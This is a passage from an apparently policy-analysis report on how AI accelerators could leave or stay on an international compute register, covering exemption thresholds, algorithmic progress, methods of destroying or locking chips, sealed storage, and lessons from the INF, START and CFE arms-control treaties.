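Both rules become more reasonable under a looser agreement, because Core 4's lot would need about 26 years to reach a limit of 10²⁷ FLOP.

### Floors that rise with the frontier

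Some proposals cover only the newest hardware. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) outlines a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would begin with unique identifiers and a registry for state-of-the-art chips. Producers, sellers and resellers would report each transfer. Older chips would presumably drop out of scope as newer ones came out.

That makes sense for this agreement, which works partly by denying the most advanced chips to countries that stay outside it. But it produces odd results when the aim is to limit what anyone may train. Suppose the register covers chips at least a tenth as fast as the fastest on sale. If the fastest is the B200, at 2,250 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the floor is 225 trillion and the A100, at 312 trillion, stays on the register. Once Rubin raises the floor to 400 trillion, the A100 drops off, even though it is as fast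 as before.

Progress in algorithms makes this worse. If the computation needed for a given capability falls by a factor g each year, the floor would have to fall too, to keep the same level of protection:

f(t) = f₀ / gᵗ

where f₀ is the floor today and t is the number of years from now. A floor tied to the frontier rises instead. Nvidia's fastest chip went from 312 trillion operations a second in 2020 to 4,000 trillion with Rubin in 2026, or about 1.53-fold a year. With g at 3, the most capable chip that escapes the register gains a factor of 1.53 × 3, or about 4.6, every year. After five years it could do the work of about 2,000 of the chips that just escape today.

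### How fast algorithms improve

The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of language models, and newer estimates vary widely. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, gives a range of 3 to 60 times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares models that reached a given capability with less computation than any earlier model. It finds yearly reductions from 2-fold to 400-fold, with a median of about 10, but calls the method "quite unreliable" because there is so little data. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) uses the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete to estimate a yearly figure of about 3.5. That estimate includes improvements made after a model's initial training, but part of it rests on only two families of models.

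For an exit rule, it is useful to compare these figures by how long it would be before 50 A100s, the most that fit under the draft treaty's threshold, could do what all 9,600 can do today. The lot is 192 times as large, so if the same chips can do g times as much each year, this would take log 192 / log g years.

| Yearly fall in computation needed | Source | Years until 50 A100s match today's 9,600 |
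|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | Scher and colleagues | 4.8 |
| 3.5-fold | *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 4.2 |
| 10-fold | *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, median | 2.3 |
| 60-fold | *The Closing Window*, upper end | 1.3 |

These times may be too short for small clusters. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues that much of the measured progress depends on scale. It extrapolates that most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 came from two changes whose benefits grow with the amount of computation a developer uses. One was the switch from the LSTM, an older type of neural network, to the transformer. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. If that is right, someone with 50 old chips gains less from new algorithms than the headline figures imply.

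I still wouldn't base a rule on the slow end of the range. Progress can come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer alone cut the computation needed 7.2-fold, which is about two years of progress at the average rate. Their draft addresses this by banning research into more efficient training and into training spread over many sites. Even if the ban stopped progress completely, the right floor would stay where it was, and no value of g above 1 justifies raising it.

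### The exemption for small holdings

The draft treaty's threshold of 16 H100-equivalents is a total speed of 15,840 trillion operations a second. The most A100s that stay under it is 50, at 15,600 trillion, since a 51st brings the total to 15,912 trillion. Core 4's lot could be split into exactly 192 holdings of 50, each of which looks exempt.

Scher and colleagues chose a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents as a compromise. Few individuals own that much hardware, so hobbyists wouldn't cross the threshold by accident, and a lower one would be harder to enforce. They expect inspectors to find sites of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think anything below 100 may be quite difficult. Their timetable gives governments until the second year to register clusters of 16 and lists "Never" for a single H100-equivalent. They also say the threshold might have to drop to 8 H100-equivalents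 (25 A100s).

The draft addresses splitting in several ways. Its definition of a cluster covers chips in one place, chips in separate machines joined by fast links, and chips networked at any speed to work together. If the 192 owners ran one job over slow internet connections, they would legally have a single cluster of 3,025 H100-equivalents. Small holdings may not be pooled or "rotated among sites to defeat monitoring". Governments also promise not to break up or reassign chips to bring a set below the threshold.

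However, the ban on splitting depends on the purpose of the split. A reseller that sells 50 A100s to each of 192 universities is doing ordinary business, but the chips end up in the same places as they would in a deliberate evasion. The ban on regrouping is clearer, but somebody has to notice the regrouping. The draft relies on "reasonable efforts" to monitor sales, which its commentary applies to sales above one H100-equivalent. Three A100s come to 0.95 H100-equivalents, so an owner could sell the whole lot in 3,200 batches of three and stay below that threshold in every sale.

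Another paragraph of the draft requires advance notice of any planned transfer of AI chips. Read literally, this would cover every batch, which makes the two provisions hard to reconcile. Scher and colleagues say they didn't require registration of all small sales because they expect few loose chips to remain once governments have catalogued the clusters. That is plausible when the agreement begins, but it stops being true if retired chips leave the clusters in small lots for years afterwards.

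Nuclear rules cap the total that a country may have exempt at once, but the draft has no such cap. Adding one for chips would make it hard to combine a generous exemption with a low limit on training. With a training limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, a cap of 80 H100-equivalents would keep a country's exempt chips from reaching the limit in less than a year, but it would allow only five exempt holdings of the maximum size, too few for any country with universities. With a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the cap could be 8,000 H100-equivalents, enough for 500 such holdings.

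The exemption would also have to shrink as algorithms improved. At the threefold rate, the exempt number of A100s would go from 50 to 16 after one year, 5 after two and 1 after three. *The Closing Window* describes the end of this trend, when one consumer graphics card is enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model and limits on computing no longer work.

### Exit by certified destruction only

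Article V(7) of the draft treaty sets the strictest rule. Broken, defective, surplus and decommissioned AI chips count as working chips until the treaty's inspectorate, the Coalition Technical Body, has coordinated certification of their destruction. Anyone destroying chips must do so under oversight and use a method the inspectorate approves, and a destruction certificate records the result. Owners may not salvage or resell components unless the inspectorate expressly allows it.

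This rule closes most of the gaps in the others. A chip can't leave the register because it is old, slow or labelled "broken". The salvage ban covers the workshop that builds 40 working accelerators from 100 dead ones. Scher and colleagues also want governments to watch the repair trade when they monitor the black market. The researchers think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably already reached China through that market.

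The rule doesn't force anyone to destroy a useful chip. Core 4 could sell its lot to another declared data centre, and the register entries would move with the hardware. The owner could also keep the chips in sealed storage, and they would stay on the register.

The rule can't by itself govern chips that are already outside declared facilities. Article V(7) applies on its face to every AI chip, but the exemption lets owners keep small sets without monitoring. If no one monitors a set of 50 A100s, no one will know whether the owner destroyed them, sold them or threw them away. Chips would therefore escape the strict exit rule through the exemption.

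### An effort test for chips

"Destroyed" needs a definition, just as "practicably irrecoverable" did, and the nuclear effort test suggests one. The version for chips below is an illustration and doesn't come from any of the proposals. A lot may leave the register if

R ≥ k × A

R is the cost of restoring the lot's computing power. A is the cost of getting the same computing power by the cheapest undeclared route. The margin k is how far R must exceed A.

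Hogue and colleagues report a tenfold margin for plutonium and enriched uranium. That margin suits chips better than the equal-effort rule for natural uranium, because a restored A100 needs no further processing.

The price of a used A100 can serve as A. TechRadar's *eBay lists a $60 million AI supercomputer with 9,600 Nvidia A100 GPUs* cites an estimate of $24 million for the accelerators alone, or $2,500 each. If an evader can buy unregistered A100s at that price and k is 10, restoring a retired chip would have to cost at least $25,000.

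| State of the chip | Cost to restore | R / A | May it leave? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working but unplugged | $250 (assumed, for moving and installing) | 0.1 | No |
| Broken but repairable | $1,400–2,800 (Chinese repair prices) | 0.6–1.1 | No |
| Shredded too finely for any circuit to work | No known method | No upper limit | Yes |

Working chips fail the test at any sensible margin. Repairable chips fail it by a factor of nine or more, and even at k = 1 they pass only at the top of the price range. Shredded chips pass if the pieces are small enough. The test adds little to Article V(7)'s rules on which chips may leave the register. It is more useful for judging methods of destruction. Any treatment that raises the cost of restoring a chip above $25,000 would pass, so grinding chips to powder might be unnecessary.

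An average restoration cost for the whole lot would be misleading. If 9,500 of the A100s were beyond repair and 100 had a loose connector, the average would be enormous, but someone could still get 100 working accelerators very cheaply. Each chip would have to pass individually, and the calculation would have to allow for combining parts from several dead chips.

The choice of A causes more trouble because the market price of used chips changes, whereas the ore benchmark for uranium is a fixed concentration. If the price fell to $280, a broken A100 that costs $2,800 to repair would pass the test, and every chip released would push the price down further, making a leaky regime leakier. A tight regime would instead raise the price and make the test harder to pass. Nvidia's B300 racks reportedly sold in China for 4.7 times their price elsewhere. At that markup, an undeclared A100 would cost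 about $11,700, so restoration would have to cost $117,000. An agreement could avoid this feedback loop by fixing the value of A in its text.

Gaming cards also complicate the benchmark, because many will stay off any register. Clubic relays a calculation that Core 4's asking price would buy about 7,500 of Nvidia's RTX 5090 cards at current prices, or nearly 30,000 at the launch price of $1,999. To provide cheaper computing power than an A100, an RTX 5090 would have to be more than three times as fast if it cost about $8,000, but only four-fifths as fast if it cost $1,999.

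### Who pays

Under a destruction rule, Core 4 would lose the value of its accelerators. It could still recover the lot's ordinary processors and memory, which TechRadar values at $4.1 million, if the salvage rule covered only the accelerators. An age limit or a performance floor costs the owner nothing, so chip owners would probably lobby for one.

Governments could cover the cost by buying old chips. Buying every chip that was more than five years old in January 2026 would have cost between $0.5 billion and $1.2 billion, at $2,500 per A100 or about $7,900 per H100-equivalent. Prices would rise once governments started buying, and the bill would grow as the many chips from the mid-2020s aged, but the early years look affordable. A deposit on each new chip, refundable to whoever hands it in for destruction, would spread the cost over buyers. A deposit of $2,500 would match what a six-year-old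 A100 is worth today.

The draft burdens small owners more than large ones. Data centres with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents can generally stay where they are and add monitoring, while owners of covered clusters below 1,000 must move their chips to a secure facility and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues consider this acceptable because many customers already rent computing that way, but a university that bought its own cluster to avoid renting might object.

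Article V(7) also has no lower limit, and the draft counts graphics processors as AI chips. Read literally, it would require an official to oversee the disposal of a student's broken graphics card. A sensible annex would exempt ordinary consumer cards and give small owners of accelerators somewhere to hand them in. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to certify their destruction and prevent repairs. A collection point that scanned the serial number and paid on the spot would suit a laboratory with one old server much better than an inspector's visit.

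### Coming back onto the register

An exemption for chips would have to be reversible, as nuclear exemptions are, so the register would need to keep some record of the chips it had released. The simplest way is to mark an exempt chip's entry as dormant instead of deleting it. The entry would keep the serial number and the last known owner. The owner would not have to file routine reports but would have to report a sale.

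An owner whose holding grows past the threshold should have to register before connecting the new chips, since a run of 10²² FLOP takes only about a week on 16 H100s. A repairer who revives a chip, or builds one from salvaged parts, should have to report the chip before it leaves the workshop.

The threshold may also change. Under the draft, the head of the inspectorate can lower it immediately in an emergency for up to 30 days, and the treaty's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, must approve any change that lasts longer. If the threshold fell from 16 H100-equivalents to 8, all 192 holdings of 50 A100s would immediately become illegal. Inspectors could write to the 192 owners the same day if the register kept dormant entries for these chips, but would otherwise have to search for 9,600 chips that had lawfully left it.

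The register should permanently keep a closed entry for each chip certified as destroyed. If one of those serial numbers later appears on a working accelerator, either the certificate was false or someone has moved the number to another board. Inspectors would then have reason to recheck every chip on the same certificate.

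## How to destroy or disable an accelerator

Permanently removing an accelerator from the register requires ensuring that its processor die can never compute again. An A100's die is 826 square millimetres of silicon, about the size of a postage stamp. If the die survives, a workshop may be able to move the package that holds it to another board.

The accelerator's high-bandwidth memory is also worth destroying, because only three companies make it. Thousands of tiny solder joints hold each memory stack in place, so removing one intact is hard. The stacks share a package with the processor die, so the same machine can destroy both.

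The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans salvage but lets the inspectorate make exceptions, which could reasonably cover heat sinks, power supplies and racks. The choice is less clear for boards, but the inspectorate could reasonably have them shredded, because workshops short of good boards could use them to repair undeclared accelerators.

### Crushing, drilling, shredding and smelting

Silicon is brittle, and a crack through the die cuts microscopic wiring that nobody has a practical way to reconnect. Physical methods differ mainly in how reliably they reach the die and how much a witness can see.

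| Method | What it breaks | What may survive | What a witness sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crushing in a press | The die, if the force reaches it | The die, if the heat sink or metal frame takes the load | A bent board; cracks in the die only once the heat sink is off |
| Drilling | Whatever the drill bit passes through | The die, if the hole misses it; most of the memory | The hole, and whether it goes through the die |
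| Shredding | Die, memory and board | Whole dies or memory stacks, if the pieces are large | Fragments, whose size a sieve can check |
| Smelting | Everything | Nothing that computes | The load going into the furnace |

How well shredding destroys a chip depends on the size of the pieces. A machine that cuts everything into squares with sides of *s* millimetres would cut an A100's die into about 826/*s*² pieces. The US National Security Agency's rules for discarding data storage, the *Storage Device Sanitization Manual* (2026), permit pieces of up to 50 mm for old monitors, but an A100's die could fall through a 50 mm screen whole. At 5 mm, the manual's limit for paper, the die would be in about 33 pieces, each holding a few of its 128 computing units, cut off from their power, memory and clock signal. At 2 mm, the size for magnetic tape, there would be about 200 pieces.

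Breaking an accelerator into 5 mm pieces would probably stop it from computing. A memory stack measures roughly 8 mm by 12 mm, so it would break into about four pieces at that size.

Shredding accelerators costs little compared with what they are worth. According to *What's the Scoop on the New NSA DVD/Blu-ray Disc Standard?*, an undated post by SEM, which makes such equipment, machines that destroy solid-state storage cost $65,000 or more. Spread across Core 4's 9,600 A100s, the price of one $65,000 machine would be about $7 each. Machines built for thin storage drives may not accept a heavy heat sink, so workers would have to remove the heat sinks first. If that took 20 minutes per accelerator at $40 an hour, labour would cost about $13 each, and ten people could finish in eight weeks. The total of about $20 is less than 1% of the $2,500 that a used A100 is worth.

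Drilling needs only a workshop drill and perhaps a minute per accelerator once the heat sink is off, or 160 hours for the lot. The risk is that a poorly aimed hole goes through the board beside the package, which looks convincing but leaves the die and the memory usable on another board.

Large copper smelters heat electronic scrap to more than 1,200°C. The copper wiring melts, and the silicon reacts with oxygen and ends up in the slag. At an assumed 2 kg per accelerator, Core 4's lot would weigh about 19 tonnes, a small load for a plant that takes tens of thousands of tonnes of scrap a year. The smelter would also recover the copper and gold. But there are few such plants, so working accelerators might have to travel a long way and could be diverted en route. Shredding them at the data centre and sending the fragments to the smelter would avoid that risk.

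Ordinary incineration is less certain to destroy a chip. The NSA accepts burning solid-state devices at more than 500°C, which melts solder and burns plastic but leaves silicon and copper solid. That heat would probably ruin the die, since manufacturers generally keep finished wiring below about 400°C. But the die could come out looking whole, so the witness would have to crack it to be sure.

### Damage to only part of a die

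Accelerators often leave the factory with faulty parts already switched off. Suppose that defects fall at random on a silicon wafer, D of them per square centimetre on average. The share of dies of area A with no defect at all is

flawless share = e^(−A × D)

An A100's die covers 8.26 square centimetres. If there were one defect per ten square centimetres, an illustrative figure, 44% of the dies would be free of defects. Nvidia can still sell many of the defective ones because the design has spare components built in. A finished A100 uses 108 of its 128 computing units and five of its six positions for memory stacks.

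Nvidia has also sold the A100's die with just 56 units working, as the A30, which is rated at 165 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At that speed, 9,600 A100s would take about 18 days instead of 10 to reach the draft treaty's ban threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP. A certificate that half the processor has been disabled would therefore be a poor reason to remove a chip from the register.

A drilled hole does far more harm than a factory defect, which may spoil one unit and leave the power supply and clock intact. A hole can crack the die and short-circuit the layers that carry its power. To revive the chip, someone would have to isolate the damage and then load a new configuration, which Nvidia's firmware is designed to prevent. A hole through the middle of the die very likely disables the chip permanently. The effect of damage to a corner, or to one memory stack, is harder to judge.

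The parties could test a method by damaging a sample of accelerators and paying a laboratory to try to revive them, but the sample would have to be large. If the laboratory could not revive any of 100 chips, the true survival rate could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. In Core 4's lot, that would be 288 A100s, and about 250 can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a year. If the laboratory could not revive any of 1,000 chips, the upper limit for the lot would fall to about 29 survivors at the same confidence. Shredding needs less of this testing because a witness can see that no die is intact.

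### Standards for destroying data

Companies already pay for certified destruction, but the standards behind it are designed to protect data. The main American reference is *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (2025), the second revision of SP 800-88 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It defines sanitization as making access to the data infeasible "for a given level of effort". This resembles the nuclear idea of practicably irrecoverable material, but applies to information.

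In its July 2025 public draft, NIST described three levels of sanitization. Clearing overwrites data through the device's normal commands. Purging and destroying both prevent data recovery even with advanced laboratory techniques, but a purged device may still be reusable, while a destroyed one can no longer store data. An owner can immediately use a cleared or purged accelerator to train models again.

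The mismatch is clearer in the NSA manual, which permits staff to sanitize DRAM and SRAM, the kinds of memory that hold an accelerator's working data, by removing all power for an hour. An owner could thus meet the rule for an A100's main memory by unplugging the accelerator for an hour, though a small permanent memory that holds firmware would need separate treatment. According to the manual's glossary, sanitization leaves a storage device inoperable, but memory that has only lost power works again once power returns.

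Data standards for shredding can be stricter than a chip register needs, because a fragment of a storage chip may hold readableData while a fragment of a processor can't train anything. Connolly reports in *NIST 800-88 Rev.2* that the final revision of the NIST guidelines advises against shredding or pulverizing for all but the least sensitive data. Connolly's employer, Blancco, sells software that erases drives for reuse, but the same advice appears in the NIST draft. The draft also warns that bending, cutting or shooting a hole through a device may leave data that a laboratory can recover. Some of those methods would be enough to disable a processor if they hit the die.

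NIST's new revision offers few methods to copy because it drops nearly all the device-by-device techniques. It keeps guidance on erasing encryption keys and refers readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, or to NSA specifications. NSA tells its staff to remove labels, destroy items in bulk where feasible and mix the debris. Those steps protect secrets, but they would make it harder for an inspector to match the remains to entries in a register.

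The paperwork for data sanitization is more useful for chips. Connolly lists the manufacturer, model, serial number, method and technique among the details that belong on a sanitization certificate. The new revision also separates verification, which confirms that the operation finished, from validation, which confirms that the data is gone. A chip certificate could use the same form, but its final test would confirm that the die is in pieces.

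Recycler certifications have the same gap. The NAID AAA scheme audits companies that destroy data. R2, a widely used standard for electronics recyclers, covers data security and the tracking of equipment sent to other firms, but it prioritizes reuse over scrapping. A recycler could comply with R2 by wiping a server and selling its eight working A100s.

### Sealed storage

An owner who doesn't want to destroy working accelerators could unplug them and lock them in a sealed room. Seals show whether anyone has opened a door or crate, and cameras record the room between inspectors' visits. Scher and Thiergart think that inspectors could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately if they had access to the sites. Storage needs no new technology and works equally well for a V100 from 2017 and a new B300.

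It is also completely reversible, so inspectors must be able to notice a theft before the thief finishes a training run. This requires

time between checks < time to reinstall the chips + time to complete the run

If a state took Core 4's lot the day after an inspection and needed ten days to reinstall it, the state could finish the run to 10²⁴ FLOP on day 20. The draft treaty requires updates to the register every 90 days, and an inspector who came that often would arrive 70 days too late. Visits alone would be enough only for stores of about 1,000 A100s or fewer, whose run would take at least the full 90 days. Larger stores would need cameras or electronic seals that send an alarm.

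Separating the accelerators from their servers would further delay anyone trying to reuse them. The eight A100s in a server plug into a board built for them, so a thief who found only loose accelerators would also need 1,200 of those boards. Nuclear inspectors similarly check that a closed plant no longer has its essential equipment.

### Fuses, locks and expiring licences

A chip could also have a built-in off switch. The most permanent kind is an on-chip fuse, a microscopic link that a pulse of current changes for good. Manufacturers already use fuses to disable faulty units and to store identifiers or keys. A "kill fuse" would stop the processor from starting. Reversing it would require editing the circuit on each die individually with specialised laboratory equipment, unless the designers had left a way for altered firmware to ignore the fuse.

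A kill fuse has to be designed into a chip before it is made, so nobody can add one to an existing A100. Inspectors would also need a way to confirm that the fuse has blown, because a disabled chip looks the same as a working one. If the chip fails to start on a test board, that wouldn't prove the fuse has blown, since the owner may have tampered with the board.

Firmware locks are easier to undo. The chip runs only software that carries the manufacturer's digital signature, and a signed update can disable it or limit what it does. Whoever holds the signing key can reverse the lock, which is useful if a chip is later taken out of storage but also means that anyone who steals the key could unlock the chips. *Technology to Secure the AI Chip Supply Chain* (2024), from the think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), notes that some firms already sell operating licences that let them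 deactivate certain features remotely. It also warns that such commercial mechanisms are rarely built to resist a well-funded attacker who has physical access to the hardware.

Mistakes can also defeat a lock. In 2021 Nvidia limited how fast its RTX 3060 gaming card could mine cryptocurrency, then accidentally released a driver that removed the limit. A state trying to unlock thousands of accelerators would have more time and skill than most cryptocurrency miners.

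A chip with an expiring licence stops working unless someone renews the licence. In what CNAS calls offline licensing, the chip counts the operations it performs and slows down or turns off once it reaches the number its licence allows. Retiring the chip would then mean refusing to renew its licence. Because a new licence would make the chip fully usable again, it should stay on the register.

A licence for 90 days' work by an A100 at 40% of its peak speed allows about 10²¹ operations. If someone stole all 9,600 chips just after a renewal, their licences would together allow about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, nine times the draft treaty's limit. To keep the total below 10²⁴, each licence could cover only about ten days' work. An inspectorate should therefore cancel or use up the remaining licence before it treats a chip as disabled.

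A lock could also leave a chip usable for less dangerous work. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and a slow connection to the outside. The slow connection would be enough for answering users but not for ordinary training across groups. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. A single group of 128 A100s would take about two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. Training methods that rarely exchange data would weaken the limit, and inspectors would still have to check that nobody had added faster cables.

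Most accelerators already sold have parts of these systems, such as signed firmware, but no lock that rival states could trust. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, blame commercial pressure. Chip companies rush to release products before their competitors, which cuts into security testing, and buyers are poorly equipped to judge how secure the chips are. Nvidia also opposes such locks, and said in August 2025 that its GPUs do not and should not have kill switches.

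Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that locks able to withstand a capable state acting in secret would take two to five years to develop, while weaker versions would be possible in months. Writing in 2025, they knew of no significant progress since and thought the stronger locks were still two to five years away, which would mean 2027 to 2030. They add that fitting such measures to existing chips could take another one to two years, if governments were already tracking the chips. Until then, they think the only feasible ways to control existing chips are to gather them into inspected facilities or physically destroy them.

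### Enclosures that destroy the chip

The most drastic proposal is a case that destroys the accelerator if anyone opens it. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), a memo hosted on AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's website, outlines such a design. A fine electrical mesh or a radio signal inside the case would detect an intrusion, and a charge such as nanothermite, a powder that burns at very high temperatures, would then destroy the chip. The case would also contain a separate secure processor that checks whether each computation follows the agreed rules.

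The case needs power to detect an intrusion, so a thief might start by cutting the power. The memo proposes a fail-safe circuit that needs electricity to keep the charge from firing. If the power fails, the charge fires. The damage is permanent, so an inspectorate could also use the case to retire a chip by letting the battery run down.

This would complicate storage, however, because these accelerators would need a working battery or constant power, even in transit, whereas ordinary ones can sit unplugged for years. A power cut in a full warehouse could set off thousands of small fires. Inspectors would also have to open at least some cases after the charges fired to check whether the dies had been destroyed.

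The memo's backers hoped to show convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. Scher and Thiergart estimated in November 2024 that developers could design and test one version in under two years and then fit it to existing chips. That would make enclosures one of the few locks available for old hardware. But in April 2025, Aarne and Petrie still treated the technology as a proposal and expected physical defences to be the hardest part for rivals to trust. Mathematical methods can help check software and chip logic, but they are much less useful for checking a mesh or a case.

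Aarne and Petrie suggest that each bloc design the enclosures for the other bloc's chips, so that each has a reason to make them hard to open. Another option is to put one bloc's enclosure inside the other's. In their hypothetical example, duplicating the security parts raises the added cost from 5% to 10% of the chip's price. The added cost would be a larger share of an old chip's value. Five per cent of an H100's 2025 price of about $31,000 is roughly $1,600, nearly two-thirds of what a used A100 is worth.

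### The cost of destroying and the cost of keeping

Under the draft treaty, owners could still sell working chips to another declared data centre, so the choice between destroying and storing chips arises mainly for those that no approved buyer wants or that nobody is allowed to run.

Stored chips earn nothing, and their price keeps falling. Core 4's accelerators are worth about $24 million. Suppose they lose a quarter of their value each year and inspectors visit every two weeks at $10,000 a visit. After five years the chips would be worth $5.7 million and the visits would have cost $1.3 million, so storage would pay only if the chance of releasing the chips by then were above 23%. After ten years the chips would be worth about $1.4 million and the visits would have cost $2.6 million. Storage suits an agreement that may soon lapse or loosen, or an owner waiting for an approved buyer, but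 destruction is cheaper for an agreement meant to last decades.

The environmental case against destruction is also weaker than it first appears, at least for chips in heavy use. An A100 running all year uses about 7 megawatt-hours of electricity, including cooling and other equipment, which releases 2.8 tonnes of carbon dioxide at 0.4 kg per kilowatt-hour. A B200 could do the same work with about a seventh of its capacity and would use about a third as much electricity as the A100, saving 1.8 tonnes a year. Even if making a B200 released a tonne of carbon dioxide, the savings would offset this work's one-seventh share in about four weeks.

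For a university that runs its A100s one day in twenty, the same calculation gives about a year and a half, so reuse makes more sense there. Shredding also causes harms that carbon figures don't include, such as releasing toxic dust and mixing metals too finely to recover.

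## What earlier destruction programmes show

Arms control treaties have had to define when a weapon stops counting and how the other side can verify that it is gone. For most missiles and all declared chemical weapons, they required an agreed destruction method and foreign inspectors. This worked much better than Iraq's destruction of weapons without inspectors in 1991, or the contractor's certificates that companies often accept when they discard electronics.

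### Missiles under the INF Treaty

In the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* (1987) puts the total destroyed at 2,692, of which 1,846 were Soviet and 846 American.

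The country that owned the missiles had to give at least 30 days' notice of the type and number it would destroy, and where. Inspectors from the other country then travelled to the site, confirmed the type and number, and could look inside the launch canisters. The treaty's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Elimination of the Missile Systems* (1987) prescribed how to destroy each model. For the Soviet SS-20, crews either blew up the missile in its canister or burned its stages (the separate rocket sections). They then crushed, burned or blew up any motor casing that survived, and flattened the front section.

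Before a crew burned a stage, an inspector had to confirm that it carried no instruments for collecting data. The inspector then had to keep the stage in sight until the burning ended. Crews cutting a launcher in two had to cut "at locations that are not assembly joints", because halves separated at a joint can be bolted back together. The solder between an accelerator's package and its board is a similar joint, so separating the two destroys neither.

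After the crew destroyed a missile, the owner's representative and the lead inspector both signed a record of the destruction. The missile stayed in the count until the crew had completed the procedures and the owner had sent a notification, which was due within 48 hours.

Because missiles can be taken apart, the treaty also needed a rule for counting pieces. If a side stored a ballistic missile in separate stages, the longest stage counted as a complete missile. A chip register could likewise count the package that holds the processor as a complete accelerator. An owner who shredded the numbered board but kept the package would then still have one accelerator on the register.

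The INF Treaty also let the owner remove the nuclear warhead device and the guidance elements before the missile reached the destruction site, so the most sensitive parts escaped destruction. This was acceptable because the treaty limited missiles, and neither part can fly without one. Copying the rule for accelerators would be a mistake, because the equivalent would be letting the owner keep the processor.

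Missiles could also come off the count in three other ways. Each side could destroy up to 100 missiles by launching them in the first six months, and the Soviet Union fired 72 SS-20s this way while American inspectors watched. Each side could also put 15 missiles on static display after making them unusable. If an accident destroyed a missile, the owner had to report it within 48 hours, and the other side could inspect the site.

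The United States sent 129 teams to watch Soviet eliminations. In *The INF Treaty*, Lajoie describes leading the team that watched the first one, at the Kapustin Yar test site. He says the Soviet hosts gave his inspectors complete access during the preliminary inspection.

Inspectors under the INF Treaty could confirm only the destruction of missiles that the owner had declared. The Soviet Union declared 239 SS-23 missiles and destroyed them all by October 1989. In 1990 it emerged that East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria also had SS-23s, which the Soviet Union had supplied before the treaty and had not disclosed.

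Baker finds no known major failure in the verification of the INF Treaty or the two START treaties that followed it, and reports that their monitoring caught the few known attempts at serious violations. The SS-23s suggest that this finding depends heavily on what counts as "major", and the record would not include a violation that nobody detected.

The INF Treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019 after the United States withdrew, citing Russian noncompliance (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*, 2019). The dispute was over a new cruise missile, not the missiles that crews had burned and crushed three decades earlier.

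### Silos, bombers and submarines under START

The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I), signed in 1991, gave each side seven years to cut its long-range weapons to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads, according to the US State Department's *START Treaty*. The US State Department's *Protocol on Procedures Governing the Conversion or Elimination of the Items* (1996) sets out the rules for removing weapons from the count, which differ considerably by type of weapon.

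| Item | When it stopped counting | How the other side could check |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile missile | When crews had finished destroying it | Inspectors read its unique identifier, then watched |
| Missile silo | When the door was gone and crews had dug out the top 8 metres or blown up the top 6 | Satellites; the hole stayed open for 90 days afterwards |
| Submarine launch tubes | When all the hatches and the structure around them were off | Satellites |
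| Heavy bomber | When crews had cut off the tail | Satellites, with a right to inspect |

Satellites were enough to verify the destruction of silos because a silo can't move and an eight-metre hole is easy to see. START I didn't prescribe a way to destroy the missiles from silos and submarines, according to the treaty's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. The treaty counted those missiles by their launchers, so a country could store a missile after destroying its silo.

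Mobile missiles were harder to track, so the negotiators wanted an identifier, inspectors and the destruction of the missile itself. Accelerators fit in a van and are even more mobile, so the silo rule suits them poorly. A regime would be applying that rule if it counted only data centres and stopped tracking the chips when a building closed.

The bomber was no longer counted after the first cut, provided the cut was made at a place that was "obviously not an assembly joint". Crews then had 60 days to remove the wings and sever the fuselage, and the remains lay in the open for up to 90 more days. Similarly, a chip could be removed from the count once its die is in pieces, and the owner could deal with the heat sinks and copper later.

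Under START I, an owner could report that a missile was disabled beyond repair, but still had to eliminate it by the normal procedure, including any inspection. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues treats broken chips in much the same way.

Accidental loss was easier to claim. The item stopped counting on the date the owner gave, and the protocol provided for no special inspection of the claim. That is probably acceptable for a bomber, since a crash leaves wreckage and witnesses. If an owner reported that a warehouse fire had destroyed 500 accelerators, inspectors would want at least the INF version, with a right to visit the site and count what was left.

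New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010 and which expired in February 2026, relied more on inspecting the remains. An owner could burn the fuel out of a solid-fuelled missile's first stage, then cut the empty casing in half or make a hole in it at least a metre wide. Inspectors had 30 days to examine the remains. This is cheaper than watching the whole process, but it works only if the remains are recognisable, as a casing with a hole in it is. A bag of 5 mm fragments would be harder to verify because they could have come from almost any circuit board.

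New START let owners convert weapons instead of destroying them, which led to a long dispute that was never fully settled. The United States said it had altered 56 submarine launch tubes and 41 B-52H bombers so that they could no longer carry nuclear weapons. Russia replied that it couldn't confirm the changes were irreversible, while the United States maintained that it had met its obligations. Firmware locks on AI chips would invite the same dispute, and inspectors would have less physical evidence to examine.

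### Tanks and the one per cent allowance

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which 22 states signed in November 1990, dealt with much larger numbers. It limited NATO and the Warsaw Pact each to 20,000 tanks, 20,000 artillery pieces and 30,000 armoured combat vehicles, according to RFE/RL's *Conventional Forces In Europe*. The other two of its five categories were combat aircraft and helicopters, according to the text published by the OSCE, the European security organisation.

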